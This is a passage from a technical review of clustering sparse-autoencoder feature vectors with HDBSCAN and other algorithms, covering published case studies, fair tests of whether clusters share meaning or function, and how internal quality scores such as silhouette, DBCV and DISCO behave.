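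The last setting controls whether HDBSCAN can return the full set of points as one cluster. By default it can't, because the full set starts at a density of zero, which tends to inflate its score. HDBSCAN therefore returns either no clusters or at least two, even if the dictionary is one broad cloud of features.

McInnes and Healy describe the parameters as intuitive and fairly robust. That is reasonable in comparison with DBSCAN, an older method that needs a fixed distance threshold, but min_samples can change the result completely, as in the digits example. In *Chemical segregation analysed with unsupervised clustering*, Giers, Spezzano and colleagues (2025) used HDBSCAN to study gas clouds where stars form. They tried every min_cluster_size from 5 to 20 with every min_samples up to that value, 200 combinations in all, and accepted only results with two to five clusters. HDBSCAN does not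 take the number of clusters as an input, but a search like this lets the researcher choose it indirectly.

Extensions of HDBSCAN can add choices for the user. Malzer and Baum's threshold is one more number to set. *Exploring the Feasibility of Employing a Hybrid Machine Learning Method* (Allen and Rebello, 2025) combines HDBSCAN with k-means to sort physics students' essays, so the user again has to choose the number of groups. The combined method also sets the distance between two essays to the maximum of 1 whenever k-means puts them in different groups, so mistakes by k-means carry over into HDBSCAN.

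### Why so many feature vectors become noise

Most feature vectors are nearly at right angles to each other, so even a real family may be only slightly denser than its surroundings. For example, five features that have cosines of 0.3 with each other and 0.1 with their nearest outsiders form a cluster only between distances of 0.9 and 0.7, which gives a persistence score of 1.6. If their cosines with each other were 0.9, the score would be 44. Features without close neighbours mostly fall out one at a time, before they can form a group of the minimum size.

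High-dimensional data is sparse, which makes this worse and is the main argument for running UMAP first. hdbscan's *Frequently Asked Questions* warns that performance can drop significantly beyond about 50 to 100 dimensions. Even in two dimensions, the same page shows that a sample from three overlapping groups can be hard to tell from a sample from two overlapping groups or one stretched group. It recommends getting more data, but a trained SAE has a fixed number of features, and training a larger SAE to get more also changes what the features are.

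Many proposed families are also too small to count as clusters. There are only seven days of the week and four compass points, so a min_cluster_size of 10 rules out both families if each member has one feature. HDBSCAN can find them with a lower minimum, but it will also find more groups of features that are close together by chance.

Near-duplicate features can cause HDBSCAN to label the rest of their family as noise. Because density is 1/distance, very tight groups get very high scores. For example, a family of 50 features might separate from the rest of the dictionary at a distance of 0.9. Six of them form two sets of three near-duplicates, 0.05 apart within each set and 0.5 apart between sets. The other 44 are 0.55 from their nearest neighbours. With min_cluster_size at 3 and core distances measured as in the ten-feature example, the whole family scores 36, but each set of near-duplicates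 scores 54. Excess of mass therefore returns the two sets as clusters and labels the other 44 features as noise. SAEs that split one feature into several similar ones may well produce this pattern. A cluster_selection_epsilon slightly above 0.5 would keep the family as one cluster.

The noise label means only that a feature is not in a dense group, so the feature may still be interpretable. *DISCO* (Beer, Krieger and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard definition, in which a noise point lies in a sparse area and no chain of dense points connects it to a cluster. Bricken and colleagues' Arabic script feature, for example, would have the same meaning and the same effect on the model's predictions even if no other feature pointed in a similar direction. Conversely, a dead feature can lie in the middle of a cluster.

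HDBSCAN can label a feature as noise even if it is similar to other features. Suppose the example had an eleventh feature, at a distance of 0.6 from every member of A and B and 0.9 from C. Its cosine with the six members of A and B is 0.4, far above what chance would produce in 768 dimensions. It belongs to AB at first but drops out before AB splits into A and B. HDBSCAN selects A and B, so the eleventh feature becomes noise. If HDBSCAN had selected AB instead, the feature would have been in a cluster.

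Researchers should therefore examine noise features before dismissing them. A noise feature's cosine similarities to its nearest neighbours in the original space can help distinguish an isolated feature from one that belongs to a small family or sits at the edge of a larger one. Researchers should check the features inside clusters in a similar way. The hdbscan library gives each of these a membership strength from 0 to 1, based on the density at which it falls out of the cluster, and the members with the lowest strengths may have little in common with the rest.

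### How other algorithms would group the same features

McInnes and Healy distinguish clustering, which finds natural groups and may leave points out, from partitioning, which puts every point in some group. Several common alternatives to HDBSCAN are partitioning methods.

| Method | What the researcher sets | Can it leave features out? | Typical error on feature vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDBSCAN | Minimum cluster size, number of neighbours | Yes | Labels small or loose families as noise |
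| DBSCAN | Distance threshold, number of neighbours | Yes | Misses loose families or merges tight ones |
| k-means | Number of clusters | No | Puts unrelated features together |
| Agglomerative clustering | Linkage rule, where to cut the tree | Only as very small clusters | Forms chains or breaks up long families, depending on the rule |
| Spectral clustering | Similarity graph, number of clusters | No | Puts unrelated features together or isolates tiny groups |

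DBSCAN is the most similar algorithm. As Giers and colleagues describe it, a core point has enough neighbours within a fixed distance, a border point has too few but lies within that distance of a core point, and everything else is noise. This amounts to cutting HDBSCAN's tree at one height, except that HDBSCAN has no category for border points. In the ten-feature example, any threshold from 0.3 to just under 0.5 finds all three groups. But if the dictionary also held a looser family with internal distances of 0.6, a threshold high enough to include it would merge A and B. HDBSCAN can cut different branches at different heights, which is its main advantage here, because feature families probably differ in tightness.

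k-means starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each feature to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its features, and repeats. It tries to minimise

Σ ‖x − μ(x)‖²

where μ(x) is the centre of x's cluster. This works best when clusters are round and similar in spread. With three clusters, the best solution for the ten features is A, B and C. With two it merges A and B, and with four it splits B, the loosest group. Nothing in the output shows which number was right. The larger problem is that each feature without a family must still go somewhere, so a k-means cluster can hold a small real family surrounded by unrelated features. Someone who reads only a few examples from the cluster could easily miss this.

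Agglomerative clustering starts with every feature in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups. Single linkage measures the distance between two groups by their closest members. Stopping the merges at a fixed distance gives the same clusters as linking every pair of features above a fixed cosine and taking the connected groups. Single linkage is prone to chaining, in which a few stray points join groups that should be separate. HDBSCAN also uses single linkage, but on mutual reachability distances, which makes chaining less likely. Complete linkage measures the distance between groups by their farthest members instead. If merging stops at a cosine distance of 0.5, every pair in a cluster has a cosine of at least 0.5. HDBSCAN doesn't guarantee this, but complete linkage will break up a family whose members form a long arc.

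Spectral clustering builds a graph of similar features, uses the graph's eigenvectors to give each feature a few new coordinates, and usually runs k-means on them. It can keep together curved groups that k-means alone would split. But the researcher has to choose how to build the graph and how many clusters to find, and features with few links can end up in tiny clusters.

McInnes and Healy compare k-means, DBSCAN and HDBSCAN on synthetic two-dimensional data and favour HDBSCAN. They tuned the settings by hand on data whose groups were visible to the eye, so the comparison is weak evidence for how the methods handle features in hundreds of dimensions. K-means or agglomerative clustering may be more practical for a browser in which every feature needs a place. HDBSCAN is better suited to supporting a claim that some features form families, because it does not force every feature into one.

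HDBSCAN can put dissimilar features in the same cluster if a chain of close neighbours connects them, so its clusters still need a check for chaining. The five features spaced 20 degrees apart along an arc would form a single cluster if they were far from everything else, min_cluster_size were 5 and each feature's core distance were the distance to its nearest other feature, even though the two at the ends have a cosine similarity of only 0.17.

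## Do the clusters found in trained models share a meaning or a function?

The features in many published clusters share a word or a topic, but few researchers have checked whether groups formed in some other way would share one as often. There is even less evidence that the features in a cluster share a function. Features share a meaning if they respond to inputs about the same thing, and a function if changing them has related effects on what the model does next. A group can have one without the other, so each has to be tested separately.

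### Clusters in GPT-2 and Gemma

In October 2024, Lim, Tantia and Sinem published an early attempt to find feature families with HDBSCAN, an informal post titled *HDBSCAN is Surprisingly Effective at Finding Interpretable Clusters*. They clustered the decoder vectors of SAEs for each layer of GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B. They report using cosine distance, with min_cluster_size and min_samples both set to 3 and cluster_selection_epsilon set to 0.3.

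HDBSCAN labeled most of the features as noise. The noise share was above 90% in every layer of Gemma and about 65% in GPT-2's best layer, layer 4. Lim and colleagues had hoped that the noise would consist of junk, such as dead features or features that fire only on the marker at the start of a text. Instead, it included most of the dictionary, and they acknowledge that this makes the remaining clusters somewhat suspect too. The minimum cluster size can explain little of the noise, because it was already very low, at 3.

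The post is unclear about whether HDBSCAN ran before or after UMAP. In one place it calls UMAP a preprocessing step, which implies that HDBSCAN ran on the UMAP output. Elsewhere it describes features as "clustered-then-umapped" and says that HDBSCAN ran on the decoder matrix. The high share of points labeled as noise fits the second reading better, because HDBSCAN tends to leave few points unclustered once UMAP has packed them together. The order matters because a threshold of 0.3 has a clear meaning only on the original vectors.

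The post describes four GPT-2 clusters in detail:

| Cluster | Layer | Features | What the features respond to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compass directions | 0 | 17 | North (4), south (4), east (3), west (5), northeast (1) |
| "Side" | 5 | 5 | Different uses of the word "side" |
| Weekdays | 5 | 8 | Days of the week, and "yesterday" |
| Cooking | 8 | 11 | Recipes, ingredients and, by their labels, punctuation and numbers |

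The compass cluster looks like the cleanest of the four, but it comes from the SAE for layer 0, which takes its input from before GPT-2's first layer. At that point, the activations hold little more than the embedding of the current token. The cluster therefore shows that words such as "North" and "southern" have similar embeddings, but not that GPT-2 goes on to treat them as a group.

A different weakness of the "side" cluster is that its members may share a word but not a meaning. The sides of an argument, a box and a football match have little in common. GPT-4o mini, which wrote the labels, described one of the five features as about dominance or control in a competition and another as about the attributes of an item. A similar cluster responds to "point", whether the text is about percentages, scores or directions. Such clusters are real groups of features, but calling them families of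 related concepts would be misleading.

Only six of the eleven labels in the cooking cluster mention food. The others mention punctuation (twice), numerical values, spatial relationships and adjustments to a space. Lim and colleagues argue that the cluster reveals a meaning absent from the separate labels. This is plausible, because recipes are full of commas and quantities, and a labeller could easily overlook that a punctuation feature fires only in recipes. However, a labeller who sees examples from all eleven features will see a lot of food and might call the whole group culinary even if several features are unrelated to food. Running the punctuation features on other kinds of text would show whether they fire only in recipes.

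These four clusters are a deliberate selection from more than 2,600. HDBSCAN implementations number clusters from 0, so the compass cluster's number, 888, implies that layer 0 has at least 889 clusters. By the same reasoning, layer 5 has at least 1,297 and layer 8 at least 436. The post does not compare the four with random groups of features. It shows that HDBSCAN can find interpretable clusters, but provides little support for its broader claim that the clusters tend to be highly interpretable.

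### Protein features and labels from biologists

Researchers can avoid relying on a language model's labels by studying a subject that experts have already labelled. Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, did this with ESM-2, a language model trained on proteins, which are chains of amino acids. ESM-2 treats each amino acid as a token. They trained SAEs with 10,240 features on each of the six layers of the smallest version of ESM-2.

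Their Methods section lists UMAP settings of 15 neighbours, a min_dist of 0.1 and Euclidean distance, and HDBSCAN settings of a min_cluster_size of 5 and a min_samples of 3. These UMAP settings are the defaults for display, and the researchers describe the clusters as meant for their online feature browser. They don't specify whether they ran HDBSCAN on the decoder vectors or on the UMAP map.

The lengths of the vectors may also be a problem. Simon and Zou rescaled each feature so that its highest activation was 1, which multiplies its decoder vector by the old maximum. The description suggests that UMAP received these rescaled vectors. If so, two features that point in the same direction but have different original maximum activations would be far apart in Euclidean distance.

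Even so, the clusters they examined make biological sense. One contains features for kinases, enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other molecules. Three of its features fire on slightly different parts of the site where a kinase binds its target. One fires just before the catalytic loop, the part that drives the reaction, and the other two on separate regions near the loop. Each also reaches more than 0.8 of its maximum activation on the proteins that most activate the others, so the three seem to respond to similar kinases.

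Another cluster contains three features for beta barrels, which are protein sheets rolled into a tube. All three fire on the barrels of the TonB-dependent receptor family, but two also fire on other barrels. Simon and Zou scored each feature with F1, which combines precision (the share of the feature's activity that falls on the labelled structure) with recall (the share of labelled structures it detects). The specific feature scored 0.998, and the two more general ones scored 0.793 and 0.611.

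These scores are based on Swiss-Prot, a protein database reviewed by human curators. Simon and Zou took 50,000 of its proteins, used half to match features to 433 biological concepts, and tested the matches on the other half. In the best layer, 2,548 features matched a concept with an F1 above 0.5 on both halves. When they repeated the process on a copy of ESM-2 with shuffled weights, no feature matched a biological concept, although hundreds matched individual amino acids. Matches to these annotations are much stronger evidence of meaning than a language model's label, because the biologists who wrote the annotations knew nothing of the SAE.

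But the shuffled-weights test evaluates features, not clusters. A similar test for clusters would check whether two features in the same cluster match the same concept more often than two equally close features that HDBSCAN put in different clusters. Swiss-Prot concepts label fewer than 20% of the features, so they could support such a test for only part of the dictionary. In one cluster with no Swiss-Prot labels, the researchers worked out themselves that the features respond to glycosyltransferases, enzymes that attach sugars. Swiss-Prot also has gaps. One feature fired on a protein that Swiss-Prot had not labeled with the relevant structure, but a second database showed that the structure was there.

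### When the measure of similarity decides the families

In Liv Gorton's *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, InceptionV1 features from a group crosscoder formed clearer families in a UMAP plot than features from a standard SAE. The difference probably comes from how each method lets features be compared.

A group crosscoder learns from 32 versions of each image, made by rotating and flipping it. Each feature's decoder vector has 32 blocks, one for each version. Rearranging the blocks shows what the feature would look like if someone rotated or flipped the pattern it detects. Gorton defines the similarity of features i and j as the highest cosine over all 32 rearrangements g:

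S(i, j) = max over g of cos(dᵢ, g(dⱼ))

Under this measure, a detector for curves that open upwards can be almost identical to a detector for curves that open to the left, even though the two may have low ordinary cosine similarity. One of the crosscoder's clusters, which Gorton calls "divots and corners", runs gradually from angular shapes to curved ones. The SAE's map also had visible structure within families such as curve detectors.

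Gorton judged both maps by eye and did not run a clustering algorithm. An appendix describes a way to separate the effect of the dictionary from that of the similarity measure, but gives no results. The method records how each SAE feature responds to every rotated and flipped version of many images. If SAE features also formed clear families when compared by these responses, it would mean that the families were already present and ordinary cosine similarity did not reveal them.

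Clustering decoder vectors failed more completely in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026), a study of two models of gene activity in single cells. UMAP maps of the vectors, made with cosine distance, showed no groups. The paper attributes this to the vectors being nearly at right angles, with a mean cosine of 0.0007. That figure alone is not a good explanation, because a dictionary full of tight groups could also have a mean that low. If 10,000 features formed 2,000 groups of five, with a cosine of 0.9 within each group and 0 between groups, the mean would be only 0.0004. Because the maps showed no groups, the researchers instead grouped features that fire together.

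### Families built from shared activity

O'Neill, Ye and colleagues had used shared activity in 2024, in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. They took the abstracts of 272,000 astrophysics papers and 153,000 computer science papers, turned each abstract into an embedding and trained SAEs on the embeddings. They then counted how often pairs of features were active on the same abstract and divided by how often one of them was active:

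C(i, j) = abstracts where i and j are both active / abstracts where i is active

Suppose a "galaxies" feature fires on 1,000 abstracts, and a "spiral galaxies" feature fires on 100 of those and no others. Then C is 0.1 if i is "galaxies" and 1 if i is "spiral galaxies". O'Neill and colleagues dropped links below 0.1 and kept the strongest links that connect features without forming a loop. They pointed each link from the more frequent feature, the parent, to the rarer one, the child. They then removed the parents and repeated the process to find smaller families within the larger ones.

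The median family had between five and seven features, depending on the SAE. Parents fired together with their children 1.2 to 11.8 times as often as the children fired with each other. Features in the same family fired together 1.8 to 8.4 times as often as features in different families. These ratios are weak evidence, because the method grouped features into families by how often they fire together. A ratio that also accounts for how strongly features fire is a little more independent of that grouping. It was well above 1 for astrophysics, but it was 0.89 and 1.07 for two of the three computer science SAEs, so by that measure features in the same family were about as alike as features in different families.

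To test for shared meaning, O'Neill and colleagues had GPT-4o write one description for each family from the descriptions of its members. GPT-4o then used that description to predict which abstracts would activate the family. The median F1 score was between 0.73 and 0.86, but the test included only features whose own descriptions predicted their activity well. A description of six unrelated features could list all six topics and might score just as well. Without random families for comparison, the scores don't show that the members of a family belong together.

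The researchers also raised or lowered the weights of all of a family's features at once in a query to a search engine for papers. A language model then had to identify the changed topic from the new results. Families did about as well as single features, but they beat queries rewritten by a language model only when the aim was to lower a topic's weight. O'Neill and colleagues suggest that lowering every feature removes a topic thoroughly, while raising a general topic does not require raising all its narrower parts. A family's child features rarely fire together, so raising them all may also produce a query unlike any real one.

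This experiment provides little evidence about function inside a model. Changing a feature's weight adds a multiple of its decoder vector to the query, and the search engine ranks papers by how closely they match the resulting vector. No later layers process the change, so features with similar vectors necessarily have similar effects.

A more recent study has better evidence of meaning. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) linked features whose on-off activity correlated at 0.35 or higher across driving scenes. It kept connected groups of at least three features, which gave four clusters of 64, 36, 34 and 27 features. A second method that needs no threshold put 94.3% of the features in the same clusters. The researchers then assigned each scene to the cluster with the highest average activity and compared the clusters with records of the car's direction and speed.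 One cluster matched left turns, one matched right turns, one matched driving straight at low speed, and one matched driving straight at high speed.

The clustering did not use route or speed, so this check is independent of the method, like the one based on Swiss-Prot annotations. It shows that the features in each cluster fire in similar driving situations, but showing that the model uses them together to steer or control its speed would require an intervention.

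### Weekdays and months as circles

The best evidence that a cluster can have a function comes from *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024), which suggests that some concepts need more than one dimension. For example, a model could represent the days of the week as points on a circle, with Sunday next to Monday. An SAE would need many features to cover the circle, and these features would have similar decoder vectors, so clustering the vectors should find them.

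Engels and colleagues clustered the SAE features of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by cosine similarity, using spectral clustering and a simpler method that links every pair of features whose similarity is above a threshold. For each cluster, they rebuilt the model's activations from that cluster's features alone and projected the result onto its principal components. In GPT-2, the projections of three clusters formed circles, one with the days of the week in order, one with the months and one with the years of the twentieth century. The circles usually appeared in the second and third components, because the first reflected how strongly the features fired.

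A group of points in a plane is not necessarily a two-dimensional concept. Latitude and longitude fill a plane, but they are two separate facts about a place. A set of dog breeds could also fill several dimensions while only one breed is ever active. Engels and colleagues therefore score each plane in two ways. The separability index S is the lowest mutual information between the two axes under any rotation:

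S = min over rotations of I(a; b)

Mutual information measures how much knowing one value tells you about the other. If S is near 0, some rotation splits the plane into two independent quantities, as with latitude and longitude. The mixture index M is the largest share of points that fall in a narrow band around any straight line:

M = max over v, c of P(|v · f + c| < ε √E[(v · f + c)²])

Here f is a point in the plane, v and c define the line, and ε sets the width of the band. A high M suggests that the plane contains a simpler feature that often takes the same value. A good candidate for a two-dimensional concept has a high S and a low M.

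When Engels and colleagues ranked 1,000 GPT-2 clusters by S × (1 − M), weekdays came 9th, years 15th and months 28th. They had already found these three circles by eye, so the ranks are better evidence that the scores match their judgement than that the scores can be used to discover new concepts. A second way of combining the scores ranked months 105th. Engels and colleagues say it is unclear why they did not find more interpretable examples.

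They then tested whether models use the circles. They gave models 49 questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, and 144 similar questions about months. Llama 3 8B answered 29 of the weekday questions and 143 of the month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 got only 8 and 10, about what guessing would give. So GPT-2 shows no sign of using its circles for this task. This matters for the weekday cluster that Lim and colleagues found, which also comes from GPT-2.

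For Mistral and Llama, the researchers moved the model's activation to the position of a different day on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the questions. If the model uses the circle, its answer should change to fit the new day. In early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing the layer's entire activation with one from a question about the new day.

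In this first experiment, the researchers found the circle by fitting it to activations, so they did not test the clusters. In a second one, they used the plane found by clustering in layer 8 of Mistral. Moving the activation within that plane raised the score of the new answer to an average of 2.01 above the score of the old one. The directly fitted circle did slightly better in that layer, with 2.58. But when the researchers applied both to layer 6, the plane from the cluster still gave 2.32, while the fitted circle had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the cluster captures something Mistral uses. The researchers still used the weekday labels to fit a circle within the plane, so the evidence would be stronger with the same test on planes from other clusters.

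The features serve this function as a group. The Monday and Thursday features affect the answer differently, as the task requires, but they share a plane in which the model can represent any day.

Many clusters have a compact shape of this kind without any evidence that the model uses it. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* found that the median GPT-2 cluster had 2.18 features for every dimension it needed. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) mapped features for individual words and found the sciences grouped together, with smaller groups inside for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. It also found that the months form a loop that rises and falls in a third dimension. The paper attributes such arrangements to correlations in the data, so they could appear even if the model does not use the group.

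### A comparison with random groups

Few studies have run the same tests on clusters and random groups. Matthew Levinson did so in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, where he clustered 16,384 features from Gemma-2-9B. He used k-subspace clustering, which groups vectors that lie close to the same low-dimensional subspace. He was looking for groups whose activity fills a triangle or a similar shape with more corners. Each corner would represent one kind of context, such as first-person or third-person writing, and the points in between would represent the model's uncertainty about which applies.

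Thirteen clusters of 4 to 26 features each had a suitable shape. For comparison, Levinson divided the features at random into groups with the same distribution of sizes, and three of these groups passed the same screening. He then tested all 16 groups in several ways.

The main test used positions within the shape to predict how likely the model was to choose certain next tokens. A group passed if position predicted this better than any single feature in the group. Five of the thirteen real clusters passed in at least one version of the test, and none of the three random groups did. Levinson treats this as the paper's central result. According to a caption in the paper, one random group passed, but the figures in the table show that none did.

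The comparison with random groups is weaker evidence than it looks. If real and random groups were equally likely to pass, all five passes would still fall among the real clusters 29% of the time, because there are only three random groups. The random groups were also larger, with 17, 47 and 51 features, which made the test harder for them to pass, since a larger group is more likely to contain one feature that predicts well. Levinson would need many more random groups, matched in size to the clusters he tested, to draw a firm conclusion.

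The other tests did not separate the real clusters from the random groups. Levinson had a language model label each corner and checked whether a second model could match new text to the labels. The coherence of the labels did not distinguish real clusters from random groups, except that all three random groups failed a threshold for at least one corner. He also steered the model towards different corners and measured how often the output matched the intended label. The eight real clusters that qualified for this test scored between 0.118 and 0.419, and the random groups scored between 0.150 and 0.358. Only one real cluster, a group of six features that seem to track grammatical person, scored higher than the best random group.

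These results cast doubt on studies that report only interpretable labels or successful steering, because both can look reasonable even for a random group of features.

### Features that respond alike but act differently

Features in a cluster could share a meaning without sharing a function, because some features mainly respond to the input while others mainly affect the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) separates the two kinds and argues that earlier steering attempts had weak results partly because researchers chose the wrong features. The features in a cluster with both kinds might all fire on a single topic, but only some would affect the output when a researcher changed them.

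*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) adds that a feature can have a consistent function without favouring the same words each time. For example, a feature that helped a model repeat an earlier name would favour "Mary" in one text and "John" in another. Comparing the words that two such features make more likely could miss what they have in common. The paper instead proposes repeating an intervention in many contexts and checking whether the effects form a consistent pattern.

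In the protein model, six features that could all reasonably be labeled "glycine", after the amino acid, seem to share a meaning but not a function. Three of them fire on glycine where it appears at every third position in a chain, and the other three fire on glycine anywhere. When Simon and Zou raised the activations of the first three on a single glycine, the model became more likely to predict another glycine three places later. Raising the other three in the same way affected only the prediction at the changed position.

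*Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) did a similar test by switching off features in a transformer trained on recordings of brain activity, some made while animals watched moving stripes. Removing a group of features that responded to stripes at 0 degrees made it much harder to identify those stripes from the model's activity, but had little effect on identifying stripes at other angles. Another ablation cut the accuracy of identifying one type of brain cell from 0.73 to 0.56 without affecting the accuracy for a second type.

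A test of shared function requires changing a whole group of features and checking that the effect is specific, and both studies did this. But the researchers chose their groups by what the features respond to, rather than by clustering decoder vectors. The experiments therefore show how to test a cluster, but they don't show that clustering decoder vectors finds groups with a shared function.

### How to test a proposed family fairly

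A fair test starts with the choice of clusters. The researcher should fix the clustering settings first, then draw perhaps 100 clusters at random, instead of picking interesting ones. Each cluster also needs comparison groups with the same number of features, similar firing rates and similar activation strengths. Different comparison groups rule out different explanations:

| Comparison group | How to form it | What it helps to rule out |
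|---|---|---|
| Random features | Draw them from the whole dictionary | The labeller can find a theme in anything |
| Nearest neighbours | Take a feature outside the cluster and its closest neighbours | Any group of close features would do as well |
| Same word | Take features outside the cluster that fire on the same word | The features share a word but not a meaning |

The comparison with nearest neighbours is the most demanding and the most informative. If a cluster does better than random features, that shows only that similar decoder vectors tend to have similar meanings. To show that HDBSCAN drew the cluster's boundary in the right place, the cluster has to do better than other groups whose members are just as close together.

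The labeller, whether a person or a language model, should see examples from clusters and comparison groups in random order without knowing which is which. The labeller must also be allowed to answer "no common theme". If a labeller finds a theme in 80% of clusters, 60% of nearest-neighbour groups and 10% of random groups, only 20 percentage points of the 80% could be due to the clustering, because nearest-neighbour groups reach 60% without it.

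**Held-out features and inputs.** A label should also predict something the labeller has not seen. For the cooking cluster, the labeller could write a label from six of the eleven features. A second judge would then use the label to pick out the other five from a set that also includes five close features from outside the cluster. If the label is "cooking" and the punctuation features really fire only in recipes, the judge should be able to find them from new examples of their activity. A label for the "side" cluster should be tested on texts that express the same idea in other words, such as "faction" or "flank". If the features don't fire on those texts, they probably respond to the word "side" rather than the idea.

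**Switching the group off.** To test function, the researcher sets every feature in group G to zero and measures how much worse the model predicts a set of texts T:

Δ(G, T) = loss with G switched off − normal loss

The specific effect is Δ on texts about the topic minus Δ on other texts. The researcher should choose the topic texts independently, for example from a recipe website, because choosing texts that the group fires on would nearly guarantee a large effect. Suppose switching off the cooking cluster had a specific effect of 0.07, and switching off nearest-neighbour groups that also fire on recipes had an average specific effect of 0.06. There would then be little reason to consider the cluster a special unit.

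**Steering the group.** Comparisons are harder here, because similar vectors add up to a larger push. If n vectors of length one have an average cosine of c with each other, their sum has a length of

√(n + n(n − 1)c)

The sum of ten unit-length feature vectors has a length of 9.5 if their average cosine is 0.9, but only 3.2 if they are at right angles. Raising every feature by the same amount would therefore push the model about three times as hard with the cluster as with random features, and this alone would make the cluster appear more effective. The researcher should make the total push the same length in both cases, and should also try a push of that length along the best single feature. In a tight cluster, that feature points in almost the same direction as the sum, so the other features may add very little.

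Raising all the features together is also the wrong test for some families. If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle, their positions in the circle's plane add up to zero. Raising all seven would cancel everything that distinguishes one day from another and leave only what they have in common. Engels and colleagues used a better test. They changed one day to another and checked whether the model's answer changed to match.

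Reports should give the share of clusters that pass alongside coverage. In the study by Lim and colleagues, fewer than 10% of Gemma's features joined a cluster, so even if every cluster had passed every test, most features would still have been ungrouped.

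## What do internal quality scores measure?

Internal quality scores measure how closely a clustering matches a particular idea of a cluster. Different scores assume different ideas, so two of them can rank the same clusterings in opposite orders. The scores use only the points' positions and cluster labels, so they take much less work than testing what the features respond to or what they do. Researchers often cite them as evidence that a clustering is good.

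### Silhouette

Peter Rousseeuw introduced the silhouette score in 1987. For each feature i, it compares two averages. The first, a(i), is the mean distance from i to the other members of its own cluster. The second, b(i), is the mean distance from i to the members of the nearest other cluster:

s(i) = (b(i) − a(i)) / max{a(i), b(i)}

A feature's silhouette score runs from −1 to 1. It is close to 1 if the feature is much closer to its own cluster than to any other, and negative if it is closer to another cluster. The score for a whole clustering is usually the mean over all features.

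Silhouette is highest for compact, roughly round clusters because a(i) is an average over the whole cluster. For example, suppose the five features spaced 20 degrees apart along an arc are at right angles to every other cluster. Neighbours on the arc have a cosine of 0.94, but the five features' mean silhouette with cosine distance is 0.72 because the two ends of the arc are far apart.

In that example b(i) is 1, so s(i) is the mean cosine similarity between feature i and the rest of its cluster. Most unrelated feature vectors are nearly at right angles to each other, so silhouette may provide little information beyond the average cosine similarity within each cluster.

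The Davies–Bouldin index is another common score. For each pair of clusters, it divides their combined spread by the distance between their centres. It then takes the largest ratio for each cluster and averages these across all clusters. Lower values are better.

### DBCV and DISCO

Density-based scores look at the gaps between neighbouring points instead of average distances. Moulavi, Campello and others introduced DBCV (Density-Based Clustering Validation) in 2014. It builds a minimum spanning tree inside each cluster from mutual reachability distances, the same kind of distance that HDBSCAN uses, and ignores the points at the tips of the tree. L(C) is the longest remaining link in cluster C, and G(C) is the shortest distance from C to another cluster. The score is

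V(C) = (G(C) − L(C)) / max{G(C), L(C)}

DBCV = Σ (|C| / n) V(C)

where |C| is the number of features in C and n is the number of features in the dataset, including noise. V(C) is positive if the gap around the cluster is wider than the largest gap inside it.

DISCO, which Beer and colleagues proposed, uses a different distance, called the density-connectivity distance. A route from feature x to feature y can go directly or pass through other features in smaller steps. Each route has a longest step, and the density-connectivity distance is the smallest of these longest steps over all routes, with steps again measured by mutual reachability distance. Entezari (2026) points out in *Fast and Memory-Light Evaluation of Density-Based Clusterings with the DISCO Index* that, for features in clusters, DISCO is exactly the silhouette formula applied to these distances.

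DISCO scores noise features separately, by how sparse their surroundings are and how far they are from every cluster. If κ(x) is the core distance of feature x, κ(C) is the largest core distance in cluster C, and m(x, C) is the smallest density-connectivity distance from x to C, then

sparse(x) = min over C of (κ(x) − κ(C)) / max{κ(x), κ(C)}

far(x) = min over C of (m(x, C) − κ(C)) / max{m(x, C), κ(C)}

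The feature's score is the lower of the two, and DISCO is the mean score over all features, clustered or not.

The difference between averages and gaps matters most for long or curved clusters. Beer and colleagues tested the scores on three interlocking spirals, comparing the true spirals with k-means clusters that cut across them.

| Score | True spirals | k-means clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Silhouette | 0.00 | 0.36 |
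| DBCV | 0.55 | −0.96 |
| DISCO | 0.59 | 0.00 |

Here, the wrong clustering has the best silhouette score, while the right one does best on both density scores. This difference could matter for features that lie along a circle, such as those for weekdays. But a high density score does not mean that all the features in a cluster are similar. The two ends of the arc point in very different directions, yet its five features have a DISCO score of 0.94 if each core distance is the distance to the nearest other feature.

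### Three answers for ten features

HDBSCAN finds the clusters A, B and C in the ten-feature example. A researcher could also merge A and B, which are 0.5 apart, or label B, the loosest group, as noise. With cosine distance, the scores are:

| Clustering | Silhouette | DBCV | DISCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| A and B merged, C | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| A and C, with B as noise | 0.75 (without B) | 0.52 | 0.57 |

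Silhouette is higher when A and B are merged. For a feature in B, the mean distance to its own cluster rises from 0.30 to 0.42, but the mean distance to the nearest other cluster rises from 0.5 to 0.9, because that cluster is now C instead of A. The silhouette of B's features rises from 0.40 to 0.53, while A's falls only slightly, from 0.60 to 0.58. DISCO gives the same result because the density-connectivity distances in this example equal the ordinary ones.

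DBCV is lower for the merged cluster because that cluster has a gap of 0.5 in the middle. HDBSCAN also keeps A and B separate, but it does so because A is so tight. Both groupings describe the ten features correctly at different levels of detail, so the merged version's higher silhouette does not make it the true one.

The DISCO values in the table use the distance to the second-nearest other feature as each feature's core distance, as in the original example. With DISCO's default setting of five neighbours, the three-cluster answer scores 0 and the merged one 0.27. Groups of three or four are too small for that setting, so every feature's core distance reaches outside its group. Beer and colleagues found that DISCO scores change little over a wide range of neighbour settings, but they tested this on a synthetic dataset with ten clusters, not on families this small. Anyone scoring small feature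 families should lower the setting and report it.

### How the scores treat noise

HDBSCAN can label most feature vectors as noise, so how researchers treat noise can affect a score more than the quality of the clusters does. They have four main options, and each biases the score.

**Dropping noise before scoring** hides low coverage. In the ten-feature example, discarding the real group B raises the silhouette score from 0.59 to 0.75. Beer and colleagues warn that someone could get a very high score by keeping two dense, distant clusters and calling everything else noise.

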